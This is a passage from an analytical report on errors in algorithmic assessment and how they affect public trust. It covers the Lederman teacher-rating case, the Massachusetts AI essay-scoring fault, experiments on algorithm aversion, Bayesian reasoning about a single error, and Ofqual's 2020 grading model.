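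Most of these errors are hard to see because the grade is off by only one and the student has no second mark to compare it with. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* put an earlier set of Ofqual's figures in a headline, but readers could not tell which papers had the wrong grade. Human errors also tend to be isolated, so finding one rarely leads to others. These are reasons to expect people to notice human errors less often than algorithmic ones, but Ofqual's figures do not include a comparable detection rate for algorithms.

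### Sheri Lederman's growth score

Sheri Lederman had taught in Great Neck, New York, since 1997. The state's statistical model compared each pupil's test results with those of similar pupils across the state. In 2012–13, it gave Lederman 14 points out of 20 for her pupils' progress, which counted as "Effective". The next year it gave her 1 point, which counted as "Ineffective". People often call such results value-added scores, although New York's measure was technically a student growth percentile (Education Week, 2016).

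Lederman had other evidence of how well she taught. In the year of the bad score, 61 per cent of her fourth-grade pupils met or exceeded the state's standard in English and 72 per cent did so in maths, compared with a state average of 31 per cent. Her principal and superintendent both called this "extraordinarily effective teaching". The state offered no way to appeal against the score, so she went to court in October 2014 and eventually submitted statements from seven experts, eight parents and two former pupils.

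One of her examples was a pupil who had scored 394 in maths the year before, which was in the 100th percentile. The model predicted 399. The child got 64 questions right and two wrong, which converted to 377, and the shortfall gave Lederman a growth score of 27 out of 100 for that pupil. A pupil who starts at the top of the scale has almost no room to improve, so a couple of mistakes can look like the result of poor teaching.

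The state replied that she was confusing achievement with growth. Its expert, an economist at the company that developed the model, calculated that 26 of her 32 pupils had done less well than similar pupils elsewhere. He also found that, of the 100 teachers with the most similar pupils, 85 were rated effective or better and three were rated ineffective. A high-achieving class therefore did not make a bad rating inevitable.

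In Supreme Court, Albany County's *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016), Justice Roger McDonough ruled that her score was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that it lacked a sound basis in reason or the facts. He gave five reasons:

- Detailed evidence showed bias against teachers whose pupils were at either end of the range.
- Lederman's class was small and had a relatively large share of high performers.
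- High-performing pupils could not show as much growth as lower-performing ones.
- The state had not explained the fall from 14 to 1, although her pupils' results were statistically similar in the two years.
- The model put fixed percentages of teachers into its four categories, whether pupils across the state had improved or declined.

He called the last reason the most telling. Under the fixed percentages, 7 per cent of teachers would be "Ineffective" every year.

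The judge set aside only Lederman's score and did not decide what it should have been. The model may have calculated the score exactly as designed, so the case was mainly about whether the design made sense. He ruled that her challenge to the whole system was moot because the state had since introduced appeals and suspended the use of the scores in employment decisions for four years. Education Week wrote that this was apparently the first time a court had sided with a teacher in a dispute over evaluation methods, but that the ruling was not very far-reaching.

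Many other teachers may have had equally puzzling scores. Carol Burris, a principal, testified for Lederman that about a third of teachers had moved a whole rating category between years. Few of them could have assembled seven experts. After the ruling, Aaron Pallas, another of Lederman's experts, asked whether it was any wonder that teachers, parents and citizens did not see the state's ratings as legitimate, as quoted in Teachers College, Columbia University's *Rating Teachers by Students' Test Scores is "Arbitrary and Capricious"* (2016). His question is an argument about legitimacy and does not measure public trust.

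### The Massachusetts essay scores

Lederman waited about 19 months for a court to remove one score. In Massachusetts, a teacher's query led to the correction of about 1,400 essay scores within weeks.

The Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS) is the state's standard school test, and its essays are scored by software trained on essays that people have scored. In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some pupils' scores did not fit their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it six.

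*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, contains the official explanation. The state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) blamed a temporary technical issue, which affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. DESE added that the score distributions of randomly selected batches of essays had also been rechecked, and that the problem was resolved in early August. Families usually receive full reports in the autumn, so most probably never saw the wrong scores. The story became public in September, after the television station NBC10 reported it.

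Some details of the official account are hard to reconcile. DESE said that an average of one or two students' scores were affected in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district. It also credited the "discrepancy period", when districts can report problems with preliminary results. Crocker-Roberge placed the teacher's report within that period, but Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) gave tentative dates for the period of 6 to 11 August, several weeks after the report.

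The fault affected only about 0.19 per cent of essays, too few for most routine checks to detect. People also score 10 per cent of the essays so that DESE can compare their scores with the software's. If that sample was random, it should have contained about 140 of the faulty scores, among 75,000 essays on which people and software sometimes disagree anyway. Earlier trials could not have revealed the fault either, because such trials show how well the software scores when it is working properly. Massachusetts DESE (2019) reported very high agreement between software and expert scorers in its first trial, and then had the software rescore close to 400,000 more responses.

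If the same fault affected all three Lowell essays, the district had found about 0.2 per cent of the errors. Cognia could find the rest because they had a common cause. The Lowell teacher had an easier task than Lederman. Anyone who knows the marking criteria can check an essay's score by rereading the essay in a few minutes, but nobody can directly observe how much a teacher has added to a pupil's test score.

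Crocker-Roberge still thought that AI grading could get useful results to schools quickly, but wondered whether having people check 10 per cent of essays was enough. In 2026, Government Technology mentioned the errors as an example of controversy over AI scoring in other states. The same year, Massachusetts DESE's *Student Assessment Updates* announced an online portal for families that lets many more people compare a preliminary score with what they know of the child.

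### Keeping individual scores confidential

The REF's rules make a discovery like the one in Lowell very unlikely. On the assumptions used earlier, confidentiality cuts the expected number of visible errors from 28 to about 0.55. It also prevents most false alarms. If one visible error can damage confidence in the whole exercise, confidentiality is an advantage, and human panels already benefit from it.

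Keeping the scores of individual articles confidential would not reduce the number of errors, but a university would be unlikely to notice them. If a fault changed one of a department's 100 articles from four stars to one, the department's average would fall by only 0.03 stars. The university would lose all the funding value of that article and could not appeal.

The panel might not notice a wrong score either. AI can save reviewers' time only if they do not read the articles it scores, and then nobody, even inside the REF, would have another judgement to compare with the AI's. New Jersey plans to have its software send unusual or borderline answers to people, and the contractor expects this to cover about 25 per cent of responses. That would catch some errors, but it would miss those in essays or articles that the software does not flag.

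A confidential score can still be known to the person it concerns. New York argued that Lederman's case was partly moot because the public had no access to her score. The judge rejected the argument because Lederman had asked him to set the score aside and the state had not done so. She could sue only because she knew her score. The REF could likewise tell authors their scores in confidence, but some would surely post the surprising ones online.

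Language models could also make confidentiality less effective. The REF will publish a list of submitted outputs, so if it ever used a widely available model, anyone could give that model the same articles and publish the results. These scores might not match the official ones, because models' answers vary and the REF might use different instructions. But an absurd score could still attract attention, and the REF team would find it hard to show that the official score was better without revealing it.

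Neither Lederman's case nor the Massachusetts fault shows whether people trust a confidential exercise more than an open one. In Massachusetts, Cognia could correct 1,400 scores because it had kept the records it needed to identify the affected essays and score them again. The individual scores from REF 2021 no longer exist, so nobody could now work out which articles a similar fault had affected.

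## How people judge an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake

Psychologists have tested how people react when they see an algorithm make a mistake, usually by letting them bet money on forecasts. In the best-known experiments, many people switched to a human forecaster who made larger mistakes than the algorithm. This is called algorithm aversion, a name that can mislead because people who have not yet seen an algorithm make a mistake often prefer its advice to a person's.

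### Betting on the worse forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In their first study, participants played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They read real former applicants' test scores, interview ratings, work experience and other details, and predicted each student's success as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same details. The study had three steps:

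1. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off they were. Another watched the model's predictions and saw how far off those were. A third group saw both, and a control group skipped this step.
2. Every participant chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide their bonus for ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.
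3. Participants made their ten predictions and then answered questions about the model and themselves.

Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on their own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. Those who saw both the model's and the human's predictions were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83 per cent of them, across the five studies, had watched it do better. Seeing the human's mistakes did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the human.

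The researchers repeated the experiment with a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model's advantage was much larger in this task. In a further study, participants chose between the model and an earlier participant. The last column of the table shows how much less often people chose the model if they had seen both forecasters perform than if they had not seen the model perform. These figures are estimates based on Dietvorst and colleagues' test statistics, assuming that about half of the participants chose the model overall.

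| Task | Alternative to the model | Participants | Extra error in human forecasts | Estimated fall in choosing the model |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Business students | Own forecasts | 361 | 15% | 41 points |
| Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 410 | 97% | 13 points |
| Airline passengers, repeated | Own forecasts | 1,036 | 90% | 16 points |
| Business students | Another participant's forecasts | 354 | 15% | 24 points |

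The fall was smaller in the airline task, perhaps because participants could see that the model performed much better. In the first airline study, the fall among people who had seen the model do better could have been due to chance. The researchers ran a larger repeat because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and it showed a clear effect.

Few of these participants saw just one mistake. In the business-school task, the model's predictions were off by 23 percentiles on average, and only about 18 per cent were within five percentiles. Someone who watched 15 predictions would typically have seen about 12 that were too far off to earn a dollar. This is quite different from seeing an exam algorithm give one ridiculous grade among thousands of reasonable ones.

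In an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol, described in *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021), participants made 14 forecasts about the running of hospital operations, such as the average length of an operation, with advice from either a computer or a person. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when everyone received the same bad advice. Afterwards, people advised by the computer reduced their use of the advice more than people advised by a person did.

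### What people expect beforehand

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference among people who had seen no errors. They had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them change their guess. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

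weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who changes an estimate from 143 to 152 pounds after seeing advice of 163 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. Participants gave this much weight, on average, to advice labelled as an algorithm's, and 0.30 to advice labelled as people's. The gap was similar when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average the academics expected people to trust the algorithm less.

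The preference for algorithms was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

These results are consistent with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose control groups chose the model more often than the human. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof that people generally distrust algorithms, when it is about how people react after seeing an algorithm err. They also mention an older experiment by Dijkstra in which people continued to favour a computer's arguments after seeing it make mistakes, so seeing errors does not always turn people against an algorithm.

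One explanation for why people lose trust in an algorithm after a mistake is that they expect too much of it at first. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies with university students on why people neglect some automated aids and rely too heavily on others. Renier and colleagues cite this study, among other work, to support the idea that people expect perfection from machines but not from each other. If so, a machine's mistake would surprise them more than a person's.

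Participants in the larger airline study expected far too much of the model. The control group thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but its actual rate was equivalent to six. People who had watched it perform lowered their estimate to about 15. Losing confidence in the model made their beliefs more accurate, though still much too optimistic.

In the business-school task, people who had watched only the model became more realistic about it than about themselves. The control group thought that 47 per cent of the model's predictions and 37 per cent of their own would come within five percentiles of the actual result. Judging by the bonuses, the true figures were about 18 and 14 per cent. Those who had watched only the model estimated 28 per cent for it and 33 per cent for themselves, so they wrongly expected to do better than the model. Participants gave these estimates after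 placing their bets, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

People who had seen both forecasters still put the model slightly ahead, at 37 per cent to 32 per cent. But across the studies, when people were equally confident in the model and the human, most of them bet on the human, which overconfidence alone cannot explain.

Overconfidence seems to matter in other tasks too. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions and let them consult an AI system. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less than they should have. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes helped them judge their own performance more accurately, but it left those who had underestimated themselves relying on the AI less appropriately than before. The researchers suspect that these people came to feel superior to the AI after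 learning they were better than they had thought.

### Obvious and subtle errors

People also judge algorithms by which cases they get wrong. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed participants 30 sentences from descriptions of laptops and jackets, each with a label saying which product it described. Some sentences were easy, such as one asking for lots of pockets and a hood, while others were harder, and some could equally well have described either product. They made up three sets of labels, each with eight mistakes (73 per cent accuracy), but put the mistakes on different sentences in each set.

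Participants estimated the labels' accuracy at 66 per cent when the mistakes were in easy sentences, 73 per cent when they were in difficult ones and 78 per cent when they were in impossible ones. They caught nearly all the easy mistakes but accepted many of the impossible ones, and some said they had agreed with the label whenever they were unsure. Participants were not told whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels, so a dislike of algorithms is unlikely to explain the difference.

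The REF's software could likewise have a better reputation if it makes only subtle mistakes, such as giving a borderline paper three stars instead of four, than if it makes fewer but more obvious ones.

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) tested how a decision aid's errors affect people's use of its advice. To find out which cases people found easy, the researchers first had 305 people judge whether someone in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. They then built equally accurate decision aids, some of which erred on cases people usually get wrong and others on cases people usually get right.

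Another 596 people used the aids to judge 25 cases with feedback on the right answers and 25 without. They thought the aids with humanlike errors were about six percentage points more accurate than those with unhumanlike errors, although both were equally accurate. When an aid disagreed with their first answer, they switched to its answer 43 per cent of the time if its errors were humanlike and 26 per cent if they were not.

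Even so, the aids with strange errors improved people's accuracy slightly more. An aid that fails on easy cases has to do better on hard ones to reach the same overall accuracy, and people need help with the hard cases. Their advice also differed from people's own judgments more often, so it changed more decisions overall despite the distrust. People could have gained more if they had been more willing to follow it.

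### The same error from a person and a machine

Renier and colleagues compared how people react to the same error when a person makes it and when an algorithm does. The 709 people in the analysis read that either a person or an algorithm had wrongly rejected John's application for a job or a mortgage, then answered questions on five-point scales.

| Reaction | Algorithm erred | Person erred |
|---|---:|---:|
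| The error is acceptable | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Negative feelings | 3.21 | 3.04 |
| Blame | 3.38 | 3.81 |
| Forgiveness | 2.47 | 2.75 |
| Improve the algorithm / train the person | 4.64 | 4.17 |
| Stop using the algorithm / fire the person | 3.38 | 2.44 |
| Keep using the company | 2.80 | 2.83 |

Participants were a little less willing to accept the algorithm's error than the person's, but they blamed the algorithm less. The largest gap was in whether to get rid of the decision-maker, partly because people are reluctant to sack somebody, and nobody loses their job when a piece of software is dropped. The pattern was much the same for jobs and mortgages, and for mild and serious consequences.

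The last row is the most relevant to institutional trust. People reacted more harshly to the algorithm than to the employee, but they were no less willing to keep using a company whose algorithm had erred than one whose employee had, at least in this imaginary case.

In marketing, an algorithm's error may harm an organisation less than a person's error would. Srinivasan (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, tested whether consumers react less negatively to a brand when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did. The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) reports that people were more forgiving of algorithms, with exceptions including learning algorithms and subjective tasks. Both exceptions would apply to software that learns from experts' scores to rate essays or research.

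How people judge an error also depends a lot on which method they regard as normal. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies of this. In the first, 594 participants read about a college that tested its way of reviewing applications. Of 100 former applicants, 30 had failed to graduate, and the reviewer missed 16 of those 30. The researchers varied whether the reviewer was a person or an algorithm, and which of the two was the established method, used for ten years and by 85 per cent of the field. The second study, with 605 participants, used the same design for factory tests of loudspeakers. The table shows how many people still recommended the reviewer or tester that had made the errors.

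| Task | Who made the errors | Humans are the usual method | Algorithms are the usual method |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| College admissions | Person | 55% | 18% |
| College admissions | Algorithm | 11% | 19% |
| Loudspeaker testing | Person | 48% | 7% |
| Loudspeaker testing | Algorithm | 6% | 31% |

When algorithms were the usual method, the preference for the erring human disappeared in one study and reversed in the other. People still rated the algorithm's errors as more serious, but in the admissions study the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31 points on a six-point scale. Some of the apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be aversion to new methods. Human judgement is the established method in exams and research assessment, so an algorithm would start at the same disadvantage as in the first column of figures.

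### How much one error should change a belief

Whether these reactions are mistakes depends on how much a careful observer would learn from an error. Suppose that a sound model gives absurd scores 1 per cent of the time and a bad model 10 per cent of the time. An observer who is 90 per cent sure that the model is sound picks one score at random, and it turns out to be absurd. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is sound is now

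(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 0.009 / 0.019 ≈ 0.47.

After seeing one error, an observer who was fairly confident in the model should think it slightly more likely to be bad than sound. A sharp loss of confidence can therefore be rational.

Sensible scores are evidence too, though each counts for much less. A randomly chosen sensible score multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so it takes about 24 of them to cancel one absurd score. Someone who checks 25 random scores and finds one that is absurd should end up about as confident as before. People who remember only the absurd score will become far too pessimistic.

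Subtle errors should reduce trust less than absurd ones. Suppose a sound model is one star off in 28 per cent of its scores, like the REF software in its best subjects, and a bad model in 40 per cent. An observer who is 90 per cent sure that a model is sound should still be 86 per cent sure after seeing one such error. It is therefore reasonable to pay special attention to obvious mistakes when nobody knows how accurate a model is, but not once people have good evidence of its overall accuracy, as participants in the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did after 25 cases with feedback.

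The observer's starting belief also matters. Someone who was 99 per cent sure the model was sound should still be 91 per cent sure after one randomly drawn absurd score. This may partly explain why participants in the study by Tariq and colleagues judged the established method less harshly, since ten years of use suggests it has worked tolerably well. But long use is weak evidence of accuracy, and the test results participants read were equally bad for both methods.

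An algorithm's error also justifies a wider loss of confidence than one examiner's, because the same algorithm has marked everyone else's work too.

### Errors that the press selects

Members of the public usually read about a score that a journalist, a campaigner or an angry parent has picked out because it is absurd, rather than one drawn at random. Among 100,000 scores, the sound model in the example would produce about 1,000 absurd ones and the bad model about 10,000. A journalist who could search all the scores would find a shocking example in either case. Readers would learn almost nothing from it about which model they had, so a 90 per cent belief should stay at about 90 per cent.

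Journalists cannot search every score. If each absurd score had one chance in a thousand of reaching the press, readers could expect about one story about the sound model and ten about the bad one. The chance of at least one story would be 63 per cent for the sound model and almost 100 per cent for the bad one. A reader who learns only that there was a story should then lower their belief that the model is sound from 90 to 85 per cent.

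The number of stories would be more informative, because a sound model would be very unlikely to produce ten independent cases. But to interpret that number, readers would need to know how easily an absurd score gets into the press, and they seldom do. The cases also may not be independent, since the first story probably prompts other people to come forward.

Confidentiality makes a single error more informative. If we again assume that one absurd score in a thousand leaks, the chance of any leak from the 3,688 REF articles that the software could have scored is about 4 per cent if the model is sound and 31 per cent if it is bad. After one leak, someone who was 90 per cent confident that the model was sound should be only about 51 per cent confident, a drop nearly as large as after a random draw.

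These calculations treat an error only as a sign of how often others occur, but sometimes an error also reveals why the algorithm went wrong. Ananny argues in *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error* that algorithmic mistakes expose the assumptions of a system's designers. For example, Sheri Lederman picked a pupil who got two maths questions wrong to make her case, but the flaw this exposed would affect any teacher of children at the top of the scale. A zero for a good essay is harder to interpret. People who read about the one in Massachusetts needed the state to tell them how many other essays were affected by the same fault.

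After seeing one algorithm fail, people may also distrust unrelated algorithms, a habit known as algorithmic transference. That would be reasonable if they shared a designer, data or method with the one that failed, but not merely because they are all algorithms.

### Losing confidence and changing methods

Losing confidence in an algorithm is not always a good reason to replace it. In the example, the observer at first expects absurd scores 1.9 per cent of the time, allowing for the possibility that the model is bad. After drawing an absurd score, the observer should expect them 5.7 per cent of the time. This higher rate would be a reason to prefer human markers only if they gave absurd scores less often than that.

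Many participants in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues were right to expect less of the model after seeing it make mistakes, but wrong to choose a human over it. Most of those who had also seen the human do worse still bet on the human. The choice was more understandable among people who had seen only the model, but they had seen no evidence that they could do better themselves.

Rejecting a better algorithm can be rational for someone whose job is at stake. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a worker who makes forecasts with an algorithm's help and wants to impress a manager. Skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm and unskilled workers are less accurate, but the manager cannot tell which kind a worker is. The firm would do best if unskilled workers always followed the algorithm and skilled workers always used their own judgement. But if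 they did, overriding the algorithm would prove that a worker was skilled, so unskilled workers would start overriding it too. In the model, they do so some of the time, which makes the firm's forecasts worse.

This model does not assume that anyone is biased against algorithms or has seen one fail. If examiners or reviewers had similar worries, a publicised error would give them a respectable reason to override the software. Overriding it would then be poor evidence that the software was less accurate than they were.

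### From forecasting tasks to being graded

Most participants in these experiments were in a very different position from a student receiving a grade. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, they chose which forecaster to use, saw the true outcomes and had a few dollars at stake. Students usually cannot choose who or what marks their work, and no later event will show what an essay deserved. The participants were more like examiners or panel members whose work an algorithm might take over. They were less willing to bet on the model when the alternative was their own forecasts than when it was a stranger's, so examiners and panel members may be more averse to algorithms than students are.

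Renier et al. and Tariq et al. asked people to judge errors that affected someone else. This is similar to reading about a wrong grade in the news, although real readers also have political views and may have children taking the exams.

A student who writes a good essay and receives zero can be nearly certain that the score is wrong, however accurate the software is on average. Asking for a correction is not algorithm aversion, and telling the student that 99 per cent of scores were right does not answer the complaint. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they can adjust its results, but students usually cannot adjust their scores.

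Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, came closer to public assessment by having a person or a machine check the participants themselves. Participants saw a random number in private and reported it, earning more for higher numbers but risking a penalty if a check caught them lying. They exaggerated about equally with either checker when they knew the rules for checking, but more with the machine when the rules were unclear. People being assessed may therefore respond to whether they understand the procedure as well as to who carries it out. But the experiment measured honesty, not trust, and the machine did not make a visible mistake.

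There is even less evidence about trust in the organisation behind an algorithm. Renier and colleagues and Srinivasan compared an algorithm's error with a person's, so their results cannot show how much trust an organisation loses when its algorithm makes an error, compared with when it makes no error. They also studied companies, whose customers can go elsewhere, whereas a student who has lost faith in the exam authority generally still has to use its grades.

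## How distrust spread from the grades to the institutions in 2020

In August 2020, teenagers across the UK received grades from statistical models for exams they had not sat. Unlike participants in most of the experiments, they could not choose another forecaster, and their university places depended on the grades. Within two weeks of the first results, all four UK nations had abandoned the models' grades.

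### The task ministers set

The UK government cancelled England's exams on 18 March 2020 to slow the spread of Covid-19. Ofqual would have preferred to hold at least some exams with students spaced apart, but the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed it to find another way of awarding grades and, as far as possible, to keep their distribution similar to that of earlier years.

Schools and colleges, which exam officials call centres, sent in a grade and a rank for each student in each subject. The centre assessment grade was the grade the centre thought the student would most likely have got in the exam. The rank order listed the centre's students in that subject from strongest to weakest. Ofqual asked for the rank order because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades.

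The centre assessment grades were far higher than normal results. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), published on A-level results day, lets readers compare them with the previous year's exam results and with the grades the model eventually produced.

| A-level grade or better | 2019 exams | Model, 2020 | Centre assessment grades, 2020 |
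|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A* | 7.7% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| A | 25.2% | 27.6% | 37.7% |
| B | 51.1% | 53.8% | 64.9% |
| C | 75.5% | 78.0% | 87.0% |

Some of the gap came from optimism. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day, although they knew some students have a bad one. But even perfectly calibrated teachers could have produced too many high grades by following the instructions. Suppose ten students each have a 60 per cent chance of a B and a 40 per cent chance of a C. The most likely grade for each is a B, so an accurate teacher submits ten Bs, although the exam would produce six on average. Somebody must then lower four grades to bring the total back to six, and each of those four students can point to a teacher who honestly expected a B.

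### England's model, step by step

Ofqual called its method the Direct Centre Performance model. For an A-level subject at one school, it worked roughly as follows:

1. Find the share of the school's students who got each grade or better in the subject over the previous three years.
2. Use national data to work out how GCSE results relate to A-level grades in the subject. For this step, the model sorted students into ten bands by their average GCSE score.
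3. Use that relationship to predict grades for the school's past students and for this year's students, as if the school were typical of the country.
4. Raise or lower the school's past results by the difference between the two predictions.
5. Give out the resulting grades in rank order, starting with the student at the top.
6. Give each student a notional mark, according to their position within the grade, and then set national grade boundaries on those marks to keep the national results close to the expected standard.

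The calculation in the fourth step is

new share = past share + m × (prediction for this year − prediction for past years),

where m is the proportion of students whose GCSE results could be matched to their records, taking the lower of the figures for this year and for past years. In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7 per cent of a school's past students had got a B or better. The predictions were 43.7 per cent for this year's students and 38.3 per cent for past ones, and m was 0.89. The new share was therefore

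42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) ≈ 47.5 per cent.

The school had 35 students, so the top 17 in the rank order got at least a B.

The student ranked last in the same example got a U, which is a fail. The school's past results included four Us among 89 students, and the adjusted grade distribution still included one. The student would have got the U even if the teacher had expected a pass, because the calculation did not use centre assessment grades in groups large enough for the full model. In those groups, schools influenced individual results only through the rank order.

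A student's own GCSE results had little influence on their grade. They slightly changed the prediction for the whole group, but the benefit went to whichever student was next in line for a higher grade.

### A strong student at a historically weak school

Suppose 20 students take an A-level at a school where none of the 60 students in the past three years got an A or an A*. All 60 were in the fifth-highest GCSE band, and so are 19 of this year's students. The other is in the top band, and the school ranks that student first.

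In the national figures that Ofqual used for its worked example, 36.1 per cent of students in the top band got an A*, against 0.5 per cent in the fifth. If all the GCSE records match, the predicted share of A* grades is 0.5 per cent for past students and

(0.361 + 19 × 0.005) / 20 = 2.28 per cent

for this year's. The school's new share of A* grades is therefore

0 + (2.28 − 0.5) = 1.78 per cent.

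That amounts to 0.36 of a student. The model rounds to the nearest whole student, so the school gets no A*. The same calculation for A or better gives 0.72, which rounds to one, so the top student gets an A.

The student would not get an A* even if the teacher submitted one. Better GCSEs would not help either, because the student is already in the top band. A second top-band student would raise the school's allowance to 0.71, enough for one A*, which would go to whichever of the two the school ranked first. When the exam boards set national boundaries in the final step, a lone top student could get an A* only if the A* boundary fell by about 40 marks, on a scale with 100 marks to a grade. At a school where 10 per cent of past students had got an A*, the same student would have received one.

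### The exception for small groups

A school's past results are a poor guide when only a handful of students take a subject. Ofqual therefore relied more on centre assessment grades for small groups. It measured the size of a group with a type of average (the harmonic mean) that takes account of both this year's students and past ones:

size = 1 / (0.5 / current students + 0.5 / past students).

At sizes below 5, students received their centre assessment grades. At sizes above 15, the model alone determined how many of each grade the school got. Between 5 and 15, the weight on the centre assessment grades fell steadily from 100 per cent to zero. For example, a school with eight students this year and 24 in past years has a size of 12, so its centre assessment grades get a weight of 30 per cent.

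The exception made statistical sense, but it let students in small groups benefit more from their schools' optimistic grading. Ofqual's figures in the table show how closely this benefit followed group size.

| A-level subject | Schools and colleges using the model alone | A or better, compared with the national prediction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 70.9% | +0.4 points |
| Biology | 66.0% | +0.6 points |
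| Geography | 45.7% | +1.6 points |
| French | 9.1% | +10.1 points |
| German | 2.1% | +15.8 points |
| Music | 3.2% | +17.5 points |
| Latin | 2.6% | +19.7 points |

Ofqual could have offset this generosity by grading large groups more strictly, but decided that it would be wrong to penalise their students. An odd result appeared among students who took both mathematics and further mathematics, a harder A-level that usually has small classes. The share who got a higher grade in further mathematics than in mathematics rose from 0.2 per cent in 2019 to 3.1 per cent in 2020.

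Small classes are more common in private schools. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in independent schools, 2.0 points in comprehensives and 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges. Critics emphasized the gap between independent schools and comprehensives, but independent schools had started from a much higher level, and the share rose by about a tenth of its 2019 value in both. The colleges, which tend to have large classes, gained hardly anything by either measure.

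### How accurate the model was

Ofqual tested 11 models by using data from earlier years to predict the 2019 results. The most accurate included three versions of the method based on each school's own record. One version gave past results less weight when a school had fewer past students. In the four A-level subjects used for the comparison, it was 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the version Ofqual chose. Ofqual preferred the less accurate version because its errors were less closely related to the makeup of a school's student body, such as the proportion with special educational needs.

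The chosen version of the algorithm predicted the exact A-level grade for 67.9 per cent of students in history, 60.6 per cent in mathematics, 49.7 per cent in French and 26.7 per cent in Italian. Jones and Safak (2020) put the average at about 60 per cent in *Can algorithms ever make the grade?*, an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They thought this looked unacceptably low, but noted that ordinary marking is not perfectly consistent either.

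Ofqual emphasised a more favourable figure, that the model came within one grade for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. That figure excluded schools with fewer than ten students in the subject, and including them reduces the 51 subjects to 41. Ofqual had a good reason to exclude them, because the real process would rely more on centre assessment grades for small groups. But an error of one grade could still make a student miss a university offer.

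Ofqual also described the model's accuracy as broadly comparable to the consistency of normal marking. The overall ranges are similar, but the two figures differ widely in some subjects. For whole qualifications, Rhead and colleagues put the consistency of marking at 0.96 in mathematics, where the model's accuracy at A-level was 0.61, and at 0.52 in English language and literature, where the model's was 0.64. The model was therefore much less reliable than examiners in mathematics, where students could reasonably expect near certainty. The measures also differ in kind, because examiners who disagree have read the student's answers, whereas the model was predicting the result of an exam that nobody took.

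The model was probably less accurate in 2020 than in Ofqual's tests on 2019 results. *The great algorithm fiasco*, a British Educational Research Association post based on research by Anthony Kelly, explains that schools had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual had to reconstruct the rankings from actual exam marks, which no teacher could have known in advance. The post calls a high level of agreement inevitable under these conditions, but that goes too far, since the model still got about four grades in ten wrong. All those errors came from giving a school the wrong number of each grade. In 2020, any mistakes in the teachers' rankings would have added to them. Ofqual acknowledged that its comparison with marking assumed the rankings were correct.

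### From Scotland's results to England's reversal

Scotland published its results first, on 4 August. Its exam body had lowered about 125,000 of the teachers' estimates, roughly a quarter of all grades. For Highers, the main qualification for university entry, the adjustments cut the pass rate by 15.2 percentage points among students from the most deprived areas and by 6.9 points among those from the least deprived. After a week of protests, the Scottish government restored the teachers' grades on 11 August.

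England's A-level results were due two days later. Many students and parents still did not understand how the grades would be decided. *A-Levels 2020* (Cuthbert, 2020) warned just before results day that most grades would not be based on teacher assessments, though many people thought they would be. On 12 August, Williamson announced that students could appeal for the grade they had got in a mock exam.

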